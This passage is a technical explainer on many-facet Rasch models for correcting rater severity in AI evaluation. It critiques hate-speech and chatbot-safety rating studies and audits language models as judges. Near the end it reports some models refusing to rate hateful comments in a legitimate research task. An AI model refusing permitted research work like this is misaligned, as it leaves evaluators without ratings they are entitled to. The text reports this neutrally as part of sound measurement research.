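| Approval rate | 45% | 77% |
| Approval rate from a rater of severity 0 | 69% | 55% |

Y has a much higher approval rate. To measure how much of its lead comes from the raters, the evaluator has both raters judge the same extra set of answers, all at θ = 0.5. The strict rater approves 38% and the lenient one 82%. In log-odds these are −0.5 and 1.5, so the raters differ by 2 logits. The evaluator doesn't need to know that θ is 0.5, because subtracting one log-odds value from the other cancels it.

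Y's apparent lead is 1.2 − (−0.2) = 1.4 logits. Subtracting the 2 logits that come from the raters leaves −0.6, so X is actually ahead by 0.6 logits. The last row of the table shows the approval rates X and Y would get from a rater of average severity. Eckes calls these rates fair averages.

The correction also adds uncertainty. With 100 shared answers, the standard error of the 2-logit difference is about 0.33, so a 95% confidence interval for X's lead extends at least 0.65 logits on each side. With this many answers, X is probably safer, but the data don't establish that. With 400 shared answers, the margin falls to about 0.32 logits.

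### How the software estimates severity

In practice nobody knows the θ of any answer beforehand, so the software has to estimate everything together. One common method works like this:

1. Give every answer, question and rater a starting value, such as zero.
2. Use the formula to predict each rater's total for the answers that rater saw.
3. Raise the severity of raters whose actual total is below the prediction, and lower it for those above.
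4. Adjust the answers and questions in the same way, and repeat until the predicted totals match the actual ones.

Suppose a rater approved 38 of 100 answers whose current estimate is θ = 0.5. With a severity of 0, the model predicts 62 approvals, which is 24 too many. Dividing 24 by the information in the ratings, 100 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 23.5, raises the severity to about 1.03. The model then predicts 37 approvals, one too few, so the next round lowers the severity to 0.99.

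The model makes predictions only for answers a rater actually saw, so missing ratings aren't a problem as long as the design is linked. Eckes applied the model to essays from a German-language exam, which 18 raters had scored on three criteria. After accounting for which essays each had read, rater 10 was 2.2 logits more lenient than rater 15, even though rater 10's average score was slightly lower (3.48 versus 3.58). Despite extensive training, the 18 raters' severity spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range of the examinees' writing ability.

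#### Setting the zero point

As with item difficulties, the ratings determine only differences in severity, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Eckes set the average rater severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero, made the thresholds sum to zero, and put no such constraint on the examinees.

A rater's severity is relative to the rest of the panel, so a panel that is too strict as a whole lowers every θ. Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings to correct for this. When comparing groups of raters in a linked design, the evaluator should set the average severity to zero once for the whole panel. Setting it to zero within each group would assume that the groups are equally strict, which is what the audit is meant to test.

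#### Raters with few ratings

In Eckes's data, the standard error of severity was 0.15 logits for a rater with 204 ratings and 0.30 for one with 60. With very few ratings, the estimate can be useless. For example, a rater who approves all five answers they see has an estimated severity of minus infinity, because any finite severity implies some chance of a rejection.

One solution is to treat the raters as a sample from a population and pull uncertain estimates toward its average. This is called shrinkage. The estimate keeps a fraction

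σ² / (σ² + SE²)

of its distance from the average, where σ is the standard deviation of severity among raters. If σ is 1.5 logits and the standard error is 2/√n, a raw estimate of 2.0 becomes 1.4 after four ratings, 1.9 after 25 and almost 2.0 after 100.

Shrinkage makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a group difference. If the raters in one group have only four ratings each, their estimates move about 30% of the way toward the overall average, and any gap between the groups narrows. Giving each group its own average in the model avoids this.

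### Checking whether raters are consistent

A severity estimate is useful only if the rater applies roughly the same standard throughout. Infit and outfit measure this by comparing each rating x with its expected value e. If w is the variance the model predicts for that rating, the squared standardized residual is

z² = (x − e)² / w

Outfit is the plain average of z² over a rater's ratings. Infit is the average of z² weighted by w, so it depends mostly on answers whose ratings were hard to predict. Both should be about 1. Higher values mean the ratings are noisier than the model predicts, and lower values mean they are too predictable.

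Suppose a rater judges 20 answers, ten with a 50% chance of approval and ten with a 95% chance. If the rater rejects one of the 95% answers, that rejection has a z² of 19.

| Rejections among the ten 95% answers | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 1.45 |

Two careless clicks are enough to push outfit above 2 while infit stays below 1.5. In *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, Linacre (2002) regards values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement and values above 2 as damaging. He considers high outfit less of a threat than high infit and suggests deleting the suspect ratings to see whether the results change. Some researchers use a narrower range of 0.7 to 1.3.

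According to Linacre's *Diagnosing Misfit*, a very low value can mean that a rater overuses the middle categories or that raters have colluded. Fit statistics are relative, since their average over all raters is usually forced to be close to 1, so they won't reveal a panel whose raters are all equally careless.

#### Separation reliability

Separation reliability shows whether the differences in severity are larger than the measurement error. It is the true variance of severity divided by the observed variance, which includes error. A value near 1 means that raters reliably differ, and a value near 0 means that the data show no difference beyond error. Winsteps' *Reliability* warns that this statistic is roughly the opposite of inter-rater reliability. Eckes's raters had a value of 0.98, enough to distinguish almost nine levels of severity.

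A low separation reliability can mean that the raters are about equally strict, or that each has given too few ratings to show how they differ. For example, if severity has a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the reliability is about 0.36 with 25 ratings per rater and about 0.89 with 350.

The calculation also assumes that raters work independently. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* recommends comparing the rate of exact agreement between raters with the rate the model predicts. Agreement far above the predicted rate suggests that raters are copying each other or feel pressure to agree, in which case the calculation overstates reliability.

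### Checking the rating categories

The thresholds τ show whether people use the rating scale as intended. Each higher rating should require more of the property, so the thresholds should rise. For example, *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports rising thresholds of −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55 for 6,245 people answering a four-option questionnaire about computer tasks. People used every option often enough, and those who chose higher options had higher average scores.

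When thresholds are out of order, some category is never the most likely choice. Here are the probabilities for a three-point scale when θ − δ − α = 0:

| Thresholds | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 (ordered) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 and −1 (disordered) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

The disordered thresholds mean that raters treat the question almost as yes or no. The usual remedy is to merge or rewrite neighboring categories, after checking that both groups of raters use the middle category in the same way.

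### The first large application to hate speech

*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes the original analysis of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. This analysis appears to be the first large use of the model on hate speech, since none of the five earlier projects listed in the paper for comparison adjusted for differences between raters.

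Their ten questions ranged in difficulty from −2.62, for whether a comment's sentiment was negative, to 3.11, for whether it called for genocide. The order of difficulty matched what they had expected. Infit and outfit were between 0.85 and 1.19 for every question. The final score also contains much more information than a simple label, because rater agreement on the one yes/no question about hate speech explained only 36% of the score's variation.

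The researchers removed raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, and those who marked an identity group as the target in fewer than 20% of comments. These criteria excluded 24% of the raters, and further checks brought the total to almost 32%. The researchers also merged response options. Sachdeva and Boudol report that the final scheme reduced the questions on status, dehumanization, violence and genocide from five options to two. The model's good fit is less impressive because some raters were removed for poor fit, though removing careless raters is still reasonable.

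The estimated reliability of the comment scores was 0.94, but this is probably too high. One person's ten answers about a comment are not independent, because someone who misses a joke may get all ten wrong. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model that allows for dependence between ratings would give a more accurate figure. Their scale also barely separated hostile reference comments from dehumanizing ones, or threats of violence from calls for genocide.

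Estimating a single severity for each rater cannot show why comments from Twitter scored lower than those from YouTube and Reddit. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that Twitter may already have filtered out hateful comments, that their own sampling may have worked less well on Twitter, or that raters may interpret tweets differently.

### Correcting human ratings of AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the model to ratings that OpenAI collected to compare ways of summarizing news articles. The data contain 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, chance-corrected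 agreement was only 0.31 to 0.50.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater their own severity and their own thresholds, τ_jk. The separate thresholds make it possible to distinguish general strictness from a habit of using only the middle of the scale, which makes a rater too strict with excellent summaries and too generous with terrible ones. A rater with this habit has widely spaced thresholds. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were relatively severe, and rater 10 also tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

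The ranking changed substantially:

| Method | Result at the top |
|---|---|
| Average rating | T5 was the best model, followed by one trained on summaries of the same news sources |
| Item response model without rater terms | T5 was still first, followed by a model trained with human feedback |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries |

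Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked good only because lenient raters scored them. This is possible, but it is doubtful that severity explains the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so largely the same raters scored every source, and a strict rater would have lowered every source's scores.

The change may instead come from fitting a separate model to each source. Each fit has its own zero point and spread, so one logit of quality for T5 need not equal one logit for another source. If each fit sets the average rater's severity to zero, the quality estimates also don't correct for some sources having stricter raters. The estimates are noisy too, because each combination of rater and source has about 22 ratings on average.

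The researchers tried a joint model with a term for the source but could not estimate it, probably because each summary belongs to one source, so a source's term duplicates the average of its summaries' θ. A model without that term, fitted to all the summaries together with one severity per rater, should avoid the problem, and θ can then be averaged by source. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that the choice of model can change which system looks best, but they do not yet show which ranking is right.

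### Should the data fit the model, or the model the data?

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters separate good answers from bad ones equally sharply. General item response theory lets this sharpness vary by adding a slope. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, a 2026 paper on finding faulty benchmark questions, describes the usual sequence of extensions, which first adds a slope for each item, then a minimum success rate to allow for guessing, and finally a maximum success rate below 100% to allow for accidental mistakes by strong examinees.

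Followers of the Rasch tradition reject these additions. In *Validity and assessment*, Bond (2003) describes the Rasch model as a set of requirements that data must meet to count as measurement. On this view, when a rater or question doesn't fit, the analyst should investigate, repair or remove it rather than change the model.

The case for this position is easiest to see with two raters whose slopes differ. Let the log-odds of approval be a(θ − α), with a = 2 and α = 0.5 for rater A, and a = 0.5 and α = 0 for rater B:

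| Safety of the answer (θ) | Rater A approves | Rater B approves |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 38% |
| 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |

If rater A is stricter than rater B with unsafe answers and more lenient with safe ones, neither is stricter overall. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, which assumes that the difference in severity between two raters is the same for every answer. A comparison of two answers therefore doesn't depend on who rated them, and Kennedy and colleagues chose a Rasch model for this reason. Under the model, a rater's total also contains all the information about their severity, which makes the results easy to check by hand.

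The case against forcing equal slopes is that real raters do differ like this, and rater A is arguably the better one. Equal slopes misdescribe both raters, and removing raters until the model fits discards data. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) make a related argument about training data in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. They found that a popular model of rater accuracy misrepresents the distribution of ratings, which biases models trained on those ratings, and they added difficulty, discrimination and guessing terms for each item.

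Like quality checks, both approaches can exclude or discount raters from a minority group who sincerely apply a different standard. In a Rasch analysis, such a rater may show poor fit and be removed. In a model with slopes, the rater may get a low slope and have little influence, since the estimate of θ weights each rating by the rater's slope (rater A would count four times as much as rater B). *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, a study of racism ratings, instead sorts annotators into clusters with similar perspectives and gives each text a separate score for each cluster. This preserves minority views but leaves no common scale for comparing how strict the clusters are.

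An evaluator who wants to compare severity should probably start with the Rasch model, because a difference in severity then has one clear meaning. Refitting with free slopes is a useful check if each rater has enough ratings. If the ranking of models and the gap between groups stay the same, the choice between equal and free slopes makes no practical difference. If they change, the evaluator should report both results and look at the raters responsible for the change.

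### What a single severity number misses

*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers five rater effects: severity, overuse of the middle categories, randomness, halo effects (where a general impression influences every answer on the form), and severity that changes with what is being rated.

Correcting for severity can leave much of the variation in ratings unexplained. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model separately to eight people's and 17 language models' ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Standard fit checks looked good for both panels, but the typical prediction error was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The language models' ratings were hardest to predict for factual consistency, and the people's for coherence.

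A rater can treat two dialects differently without any sign of it in the fit statistics. Suppose a rater has a severity of 0.5 for answers in African American English and −0.5 for answers in Standard American English, and sees equal numbers of both, all equally safe (θ = 0). The rater approves 38% of the first set and 62% of the second. The estimated severity is 0, so the model predicts a 50% chance of approval for every answer. Each z² is then exactly 1, whichever way the rater decides, and so are infit and outfit. To find the difference, the evaluator has to add a term to the model for each combination of rater and dialect.

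## Testing whether rater groups judge particular content differently

Whole groups of raters can also change their standard with the content, so that the gap between groups is wider for some content than for other content. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning. If one group instead flags more of everything, estimating each rater's severity removes the difference.

Suppose raters from two groups judge hateful comments about both groups:

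| | Comments about group 1 | Comments about group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters from group 1 flag | 62% (0.5 logits) | 45% (−0.2 logits) | 0.7 |
| Raters from group 2 flag | 52% (0.1 logits) | 43% (−0.3 logits) | 0.4 |

Raters from group 1 flag more comments of both kinds than raters from group 2 do, by 0.4 logits for comments about group 1 and 0.1 logits for the others. The 0.3-logit difference is differential rater functioning. It doesn't depend on how hateful the comments are, because more hateful comments about group 1 would raise both figures in the first column equally. However, we can't tell from the table whether raters from group 1 flag comments about their own group unusually often or raters from group 2 flag those comments unusually rarely.

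### Three tests on one hate speech corpus

Sachdeva and colleagues tried three tests on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, all based on the many-facet Rasch model. Higher ratings mean more hateful content, so a rater with a high severity α flags less of it.

#### Separate fits for each kind of content

The evaluator splits the comments by target and fits the model to each part, holding the difficulties of the survey questions fixed. Each rater j then has two severities, and the difference between them is the rater's lean:

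Δα_j = α_j (comments about white people) − α_j (comments about Black people)

For equally hateful comments, exp(Δα_j) is the factor by which the odds of a higher rating change when the target is Black instead of white. Sachdeva and colleagues calculated leans for 4,276 Black or white annotators who had rated both kinds of comment. The median was 0.35 for Black annotators, which multiplies the odds by 1.42, and −0.03 for white annotators, which multiplies them by 0.97. The difference between the groups was highly significant (p = 0.00013). (One sentence in the paper calls both groups "more lenient" toward comments about themselves, but the estimates show the opposite.)

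These factors would change a 50% chance of a higher rating to 59% in one group and 49% in the other. The groups differ by 0.38 logits, slightly less than the 0.43 below which the Educational Testing Service considers DIF in an exam question negligible.

That difference of 0.38 is more informative than either factor alone. Even with the question difficulties fixed, each fit needs its own zero point for severity, usually the average rater's severity. The average lean is then zero however the raters judge the comments, and white annotators will be close to it because they are over 80% of the pool. Their factor of 0.97 therefore doesn't show that they apply the same standard to both kinds of comment. If everyone in the pool underrated hatred of Black people, those comments would get a lower θ and nobody would show a lean.

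Individual annotators' leans are very noisy. The corpus has only 7,333 annotations of comments about white people, so these 4,276 annotators judged at most 1.7 such comments each on average. The median lean of many annotators can still be informative.

Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. Black annotators were only slightly more likely than others to be liberal, non-religious, female or queer, so the racial difference does not fully explain these differences.

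#### A term for each rater and target

The evaluator can instead fit all the comments together and add a term for each combination of rater and target:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + β_jm

Here β_jm adjusts rater j's standard for comments about group m. A positive value means the rater flags more of them. Each β has its own t-test, so this version can identify individual raters whose judgements warrant review.

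Most of the individual terms were not significant, as expected with so few comments per person. More Black than white annotators had a positive term for comments about Black people, and the reverse was true for comments about white people. To check against multiple comparisons, Sachdeva and colleagues repeated this comparison using only the terms with p below 0.10. This check is weak because about a tenth of the terms would pass it by chance. An evaluator who plans to retrain or question particular raters needs a stricter correction.

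Across annotators, the difference between the two β terms correlated at 0.77 with the lean from the separate fits. The two methods largely agree, but this is not independent confirmation because they use the same ratings and so share the same chance errors.

#### A term for each rater group and target group

With many groups and few ratings per person, it makes more sense to estimate one term for everyone in a group:

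log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + μ_gm

where g is the rater's group and m is the target's. Sachdeva and colleagues used eight racial categories for both, which gave 8 × 8 = 64 terms, and fitted the model to 55,603 annotations. Adding the terms clearly improved the fit (p = 0.00000008), but most of them were not significant individually. In their chart of all 64, 16 have p-values below 0.10, where chance alone would produce about six.

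The researchers were most interested in the eight terms for raters judging comments about their own group. Four were significant, all in the direction of flagging more:

| Raters judging comments about their own group | p-value |
|---|---|
| White | 0.0001 |
| Black | 0.0007 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.021 |
| Asian | 0.022 |

Only the first two of the four results have p-values below 0.00625, the Bonferroni threshold for eight tests. All four are significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The term for Latinx raters was not significant even though the corpus has many ratings from them.

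The size of a single μ can be misleading. Each rater's α accounts for the group's general strictness, and each comment's θ accounts for how hateful the raters as a whole find it, so μ measures only what remains. If the software makes the terms sum to zero in every row and column, the four terms in the invented example are 0.075 or −0.075. Each changes the odds by less than 8%, but the contrast calculated from all four is 0.3 logits, which changes the odds by 35%. An evaluator should calculate this contrast and its standard error instead of relying on individual terms.

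The model also assumes that a group's extra readiness to flag is the same for all ten survey questions. This seems doubtful, because Black and white annotators who rated the same insult aimed at a Black woman disagreed about how disrespectful, insulting and humiliating it was, but agreed about how violent it was. A separate term for each question would capture this but would add many parameters.

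Agreement statistics would not have shown these patterns, because Krippendorff's alpha for whether a comment is hate speech was similar among Black annotators (0.65) and white annotators (0.69).

### A Rasch analysis of chatbot safety ratings

In October 2025, researchers presented a many-facet Rasch analysis of the DICES-350 safety ratings at a conference on AI in measurement and education. Asian raters had flagged 39.1% of the conversations as unsafe and white raters 28.7%. The researchers combined the Black, Latine and multiracial raters into a third group, which flagged 33.9%. Their model was

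log-odds of "unsafe" = constant + race + topic + gender + race × topic + gender × topic + rater + conversation

The race × topic terms play the same role as μ in the hate speech model. The rater terms account for strict individuals, and the conversation terms account for conversations that almost everyone flags.

The estimated gap between white and Asian raters was −1.05 logits (standard error 0.47, p = 0.025). The 95% interval of −1.97 to −0.13 means white raters' odds of flagging a conversation could be anywhere from 14% to 88% of Asian raters' odds. The estimate is also much larger than the 0.47-logit gap between the raw rates, probably mainly because the race term in a model with race × topic terms describes only the baseline topic. Here the baseline was gender and sexual content, which made up about 14% of the conversations.

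The interaction terms are easy to misread for the same reason. Only the term for the combined group on miscellaneous topics (+0.57) had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.013). The researchers interpret it to mean that this group was more likely to find safety problems in such conversations. But the group's gap from Asian raters was −0.73 on the baseline topic, so it still flagged slightly less than Asian raters on miscellaneous topics (−0.73 + 0.57 = −0.16).

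Even that change may be due to chance. Three racial groups and seven topics give 12 race × topic terms, and the researchers did not correct for testing all of them. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 46% of the time. None of the terms would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires p < 0.0042, or a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

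The comparison is between just 25 white raters and 21 Asian raters. If severity has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits within each group, sampling that few people gives a standard error of 0.44 even with unlimited ratings from each person, which is close to the reported 0.47. The p-value also doesn't account for the researchers choosing how to merge the racial groups after exploring the data.

"Asian" may be too broad a category as well. Homan and colleagues analyzed a larger dataset that includes the same 350 conversations and separated East Asian from South Asian raters. East Asian raters flagged less than white raters and South Asian raters flagged more, although country and recruitment may explain part of these differences. A rate for 21 Asian raters could therefore depend heavily on how many were East Asian and how many were South Asian.

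#### How many ratings did the model use?

The conference paper describes 36,400 ratings, but its fit statistics suggest that the model used fewer. AIC and BIC are two measures of fit that penalize a model for having more parameters. With k parameters and n observations,

BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2)

The printed values are 9,933.2 and 9,716.9, a difference of 216.3. The model's formula implies 30 parameters: a constant, 2 for race, 6 for topic, 1 for gender, 12 and 6 for the interactions, and 2 for the spread of raters and conversations. With 30 parameters, the difference implies about 10,000 observations (ln n = 9.21). With 36,400 observations, the model would need 25.4 parameters, which is impossible because the number must be whole.

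This is an inference, and a misprint would invalidate it. Perhaps the researchers fitted the model to a subset of the ratings to save time. Using fewer ratings would have little effect on the precision of the estimated racial gap, which depends mainly on the number of raters, but it would make the estimated topic effects less precise.

#### Diverse teams or larger teams?

The same researchers simulated 12 kinds of rating team, with three to ten members, and measured how reliable their judgements were. They report a correlation of 0.58 between a team's racial diversity and its reliability, and conclude that diversity improves reliability. But the more diverse teams also tended to be larger, and average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten.

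The best comparison in the results is between teams of the same size. A team of eight with three Asian raters, two white raters and three others reached 70.1%, compared with an average of 69.0% for all teams of eight, so the mix of raters could account for about one percentage point. To test the effect of diversity, the researchers would need to hold team size constant and vary only the composition.

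### What partial pooling adds

Estimating each group's reaction to each conversation separately will produce many large differences by chance. Ignoring the groups avoids this but hides any real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks the estimated differences between groups, as is done for raters' severity.

In an example from Homan and colleagues, a user told a chatbot that they should look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The difference is 1.4 logits, with a standard error of 0.62. This would be significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it is weak evidence because the researchers picked this conversation from 350 as an illustration.

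Suppose the gaps between Black and white raters average zero over all the conversations, with a true standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Partial pooling then keeps this fraction of the estimate:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.62²) ≈ 0.40

The estimated gap shrinks from 1.4 to about 0.56 logits, and the odds ratio between the two groups falls from 4.1 to 1.7. If each group had 200 raters with the same flagging rates, the standard error would be 0.21 and the estimate would shrink less, to about 85% of the original gap.

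Partial pooling reduces false alarms without a separate significance threshold for each conversation. But as with severity, it can hide real differences. If Black raters respond strongly to a handful of conversations about lynching and not to the rest, a model that treats all 350 conversations alike will understate those responses. Giving conversations on racial topics their own average gap would help.

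#### What the Bayesian multilevel models found

Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models to ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. The simplest version with demographics and content is

rating ~ race + gender + age + education + degree of harm + (1 | rater) + (1 | conversation)

The model partially pools the last two terms, which stand for individual raters and conversations. Experts had judged the degree of harm for about half of the conversations, from "benign" to "extreme". The researchers then extended the model in two ways, by letting the effects of gender, age, education and harm differ by race, and by letting each rater respond differently to harm. The table shows how much each extension improved the model's score for predicting ratings it had not seen:

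| Added to the simplest version | Improvement in predictive score |
|---|---|
| Interactions with race | 6.0 |
| A separate response to harm for each rater | 39.3 |
| Both | 43.5 |

Accounting for individual differences in how raters responded to harm improved prediction much more than accounting for interactions with race did. An evaluator who omits these individual differences could mistake the responses of a few unusual raters for a group pattern.

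Of the seven linear-trend race × harm terms, only the one for Indigenous raters had a 95% interval that excluded zero (estimate 0.23, interval 0.03 to 0.43). One unit on the model's probit scale is roughly 1.6 to 1.7 logits, so the estimate is a little under 0.4 logits per unit of the harm variable. The model predicts that an Indigenous rater's chance of calling a conversation unsafe rises 33 points, from 20% for benign content to 53% for extreme content, compared with 11 points for a white rater.

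This result comes from ten Indigenous raters. The models partially pool the estimates for raters and for conversations, but they give the race terms weak priors and do not pull them toward each other. Pulling them together would have been the main protection against chance results in such a small group. The researchers mention that race effects could vary by conversation, but the models they report do not include this variation. An evaluator would need it to find the conversations that divide racial groups.

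The findings on age also need care because they conflict. According to one passage, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the coefficients and a figure, younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. The conference analysis of DICES-350 found almost no difference by age.

### Finding the content that divides rater groups

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) looked for types of content on which rater groups disagree by simulating small pools of raters who judged AI-generated images together with their prompts. In the "bias" category, pools of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images that other raters passed. Raters' age made no large difference to judgments of explicit or violent images.

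*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained a model on the majority vote of each demographic group in DICES and extracted readable rules from it. For some groups, the distinctive rules were often just other descriptions of conversations the groups agreed on. The paper does not claim that identity causes the differences it finds.

Both methods reduce a group's ratings of each item to a single verdict, which can make general strictness look like disagreement about particular content. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another flag each of 20 borderline images. The groups' majority votes differ on all 20, even though a single severity difference of 0.4 logits explains the gap on every image. An evaluator should estimate severity first, then look for content where the gap is unusually wide.

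Groups can also differ in how steeply their scores rise with the seriousness of a violation, a difference in slope that a severity term cannot represent. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes measures of this difference for groups defined by combinations of characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and age.

In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) tested whether the link between the meaning of comments about people of color and their hatefulness scores depended on the annotator's race. They represented each comment as a numerical summary of its word meanings. The link did depend on race, but the interaction explained only 1.9% of the variance that the rest of the model left unexplained. Words about attacks and disease predicted high scores more strongly for white annotators, while more context-dependent material, such as Spanish-language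 disputes within a community, predicted them more strongly for annotators of color.

This finding is weaker than its tiny p-value suggests. The analysis treats 44,813 annotations as independent, although many share an annotator or a comment. The distinctive words also changed when the researchers used different word representations. Finally, the outcome appears to be the corpus's hatefulness score, which is the same for everyone who rated a comment. If so, the interaction reflects which comments each group received, not how the groups judged them.

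All these comparisons assume that demographic categories mark the important divisions between raters. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) instead groups raters by their ratings. Ten annotators labeled the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration as racist or not. The model sorted the annotators into clusters of six and four, whose scores for the comments correlated at 0.60. The clusters disagreed most about politically charged commentary. Because the annotators had similar backgrounds, a demographic comparison would probably have missed this split. With only ten annotators, it is unclear whether others would divide the same way.

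### Group membership or beliefs?

A gap between racial groups' ratings may come from beliefs that are more common in one group. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper that measured both raters' race and their beliefs. In one of its studies, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts, then answered questions about their attitudes and identity. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing.

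For the anti-Black posts, annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings far better than their race did. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less offensive (r = −0.51). Black annotators rated them as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5). The belief scale accounts for about 26% of the variance between annotators. Race accounts for about 1%, and would account for about 2% if the two groups had been equally large.

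Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist (r = 0.09). In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated such posts more offensive and more racist. Racist beliefs therefore went with higher ratings for these posts but lower ratings for another kind of content, which a general difference in severity could not produce.

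The large correlation for anti-Black posts partly reflects overlap between the belief scale and the posts. The scale includes denial of racial inequality, and one post claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", so rating that post is almost the same as answering the scale. Because annotators completed the scale after rating the posts, their ratings may also have influenced their answers.

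Rating patterns alone are weak evidence of what raters believe. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, had 170 people answer detailed questions about two posts and concluded that older and younger annotators hold different beliefs about hate speech. But their tests found no significant age difference in how the questions related to the underlying traits (p = 0.36) or in the average answers of people with the same traits (p = 0.82). The groups differed only in how much unexplained variation their answers had, and the older group had just 27 people.

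To separate group membership from beliefs, an evaluator can measure the beliefs directly and add them to the model:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + μ_gm + λ_m b_j

Here b_j is rater j's score on the belief scale and λ_m is its effect on ratings of content m. Suppose that, when the model omits the belief term, Black raters are 0.5 logits more inclined than white raters to flag anti-Black comments, relative to other comments. Suppose also that each standard deviation on the belief scale lowers this tendency by 0.6 logits, and that Black raters score 0.7 standard deviations lower on average. Beliefs then account for 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 logits of the 0.5-logit difference, leaving 0.08 for group membership.

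If experience of racism shaped the raters' beliefs, the 0.42 logits is part of race's effect on the ratings, so the small remainder would not mean that race is irrelevant. An evaluator choosing a rater pool needs the 0.5 to predict how the ratings would change with a different racial mix, provided the new raters resemble the old ones. Explaining the disagreement also requires the 0.08, which is the difference between Black and white raters who hold the same beliefs.

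## Auditing language models used as raters

Many evaluations now use language models as judges because they are fast and cheap. The many-facet Rasch model can treat them like any other raters, and an audit has five steps:

1. Have each judge rate content that many people have already rated, and count the refusals.
2. Fix the content scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings.
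3. Estimate each judge's severity on that fixed scale.
4. Add terms for each combination of judge and question, then for each combination of judge and group.
5. Repeat the audit whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol published an analysis that covers the first four steps, using nine models and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

### Placing the judges on a human scale

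To estimate severity, the researchers used the corpus's 70 heavily annotated reference comments, for which the estimates of hatefulness (θ) are precise. The models answered the corpus's ten questions about each comment. The researchers fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds between response options.

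Without this anchor, the analyst would typically set the judges' average severity to zero, which would hide any tendency they all share. The meaning of the scale could also change. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' ratings alone, the comments ranked much as they did on the human scale (a correlation of 0.92), but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart.

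All nine judges had a lower severity than the median human annotator. In this corpus, that means they flag hate more readily:

| Judge | Severity (logits) | Chance of the more hateful rating when a rater of severity 0 has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
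| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with Llama 3.3 70B would roughly triple the odds of a more hateful rating. In a wider test of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (r = 0.52). The p-value for this correlation (0.0015) assumes the models are independent, but 25 of the 33 come from four developers.

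On a larger set of 5,990 comments, Kimi K2.5 refused to rate 104 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 44, while the other seven judges refused none. In the wider test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused eight of the 70 reference comments. Because θ is fixed, losing some very hateful comments does not by itself distort the estimate of a judge's severity, but the evaluator does not learn how the judge would have rated them.

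### How much depends on the prompt

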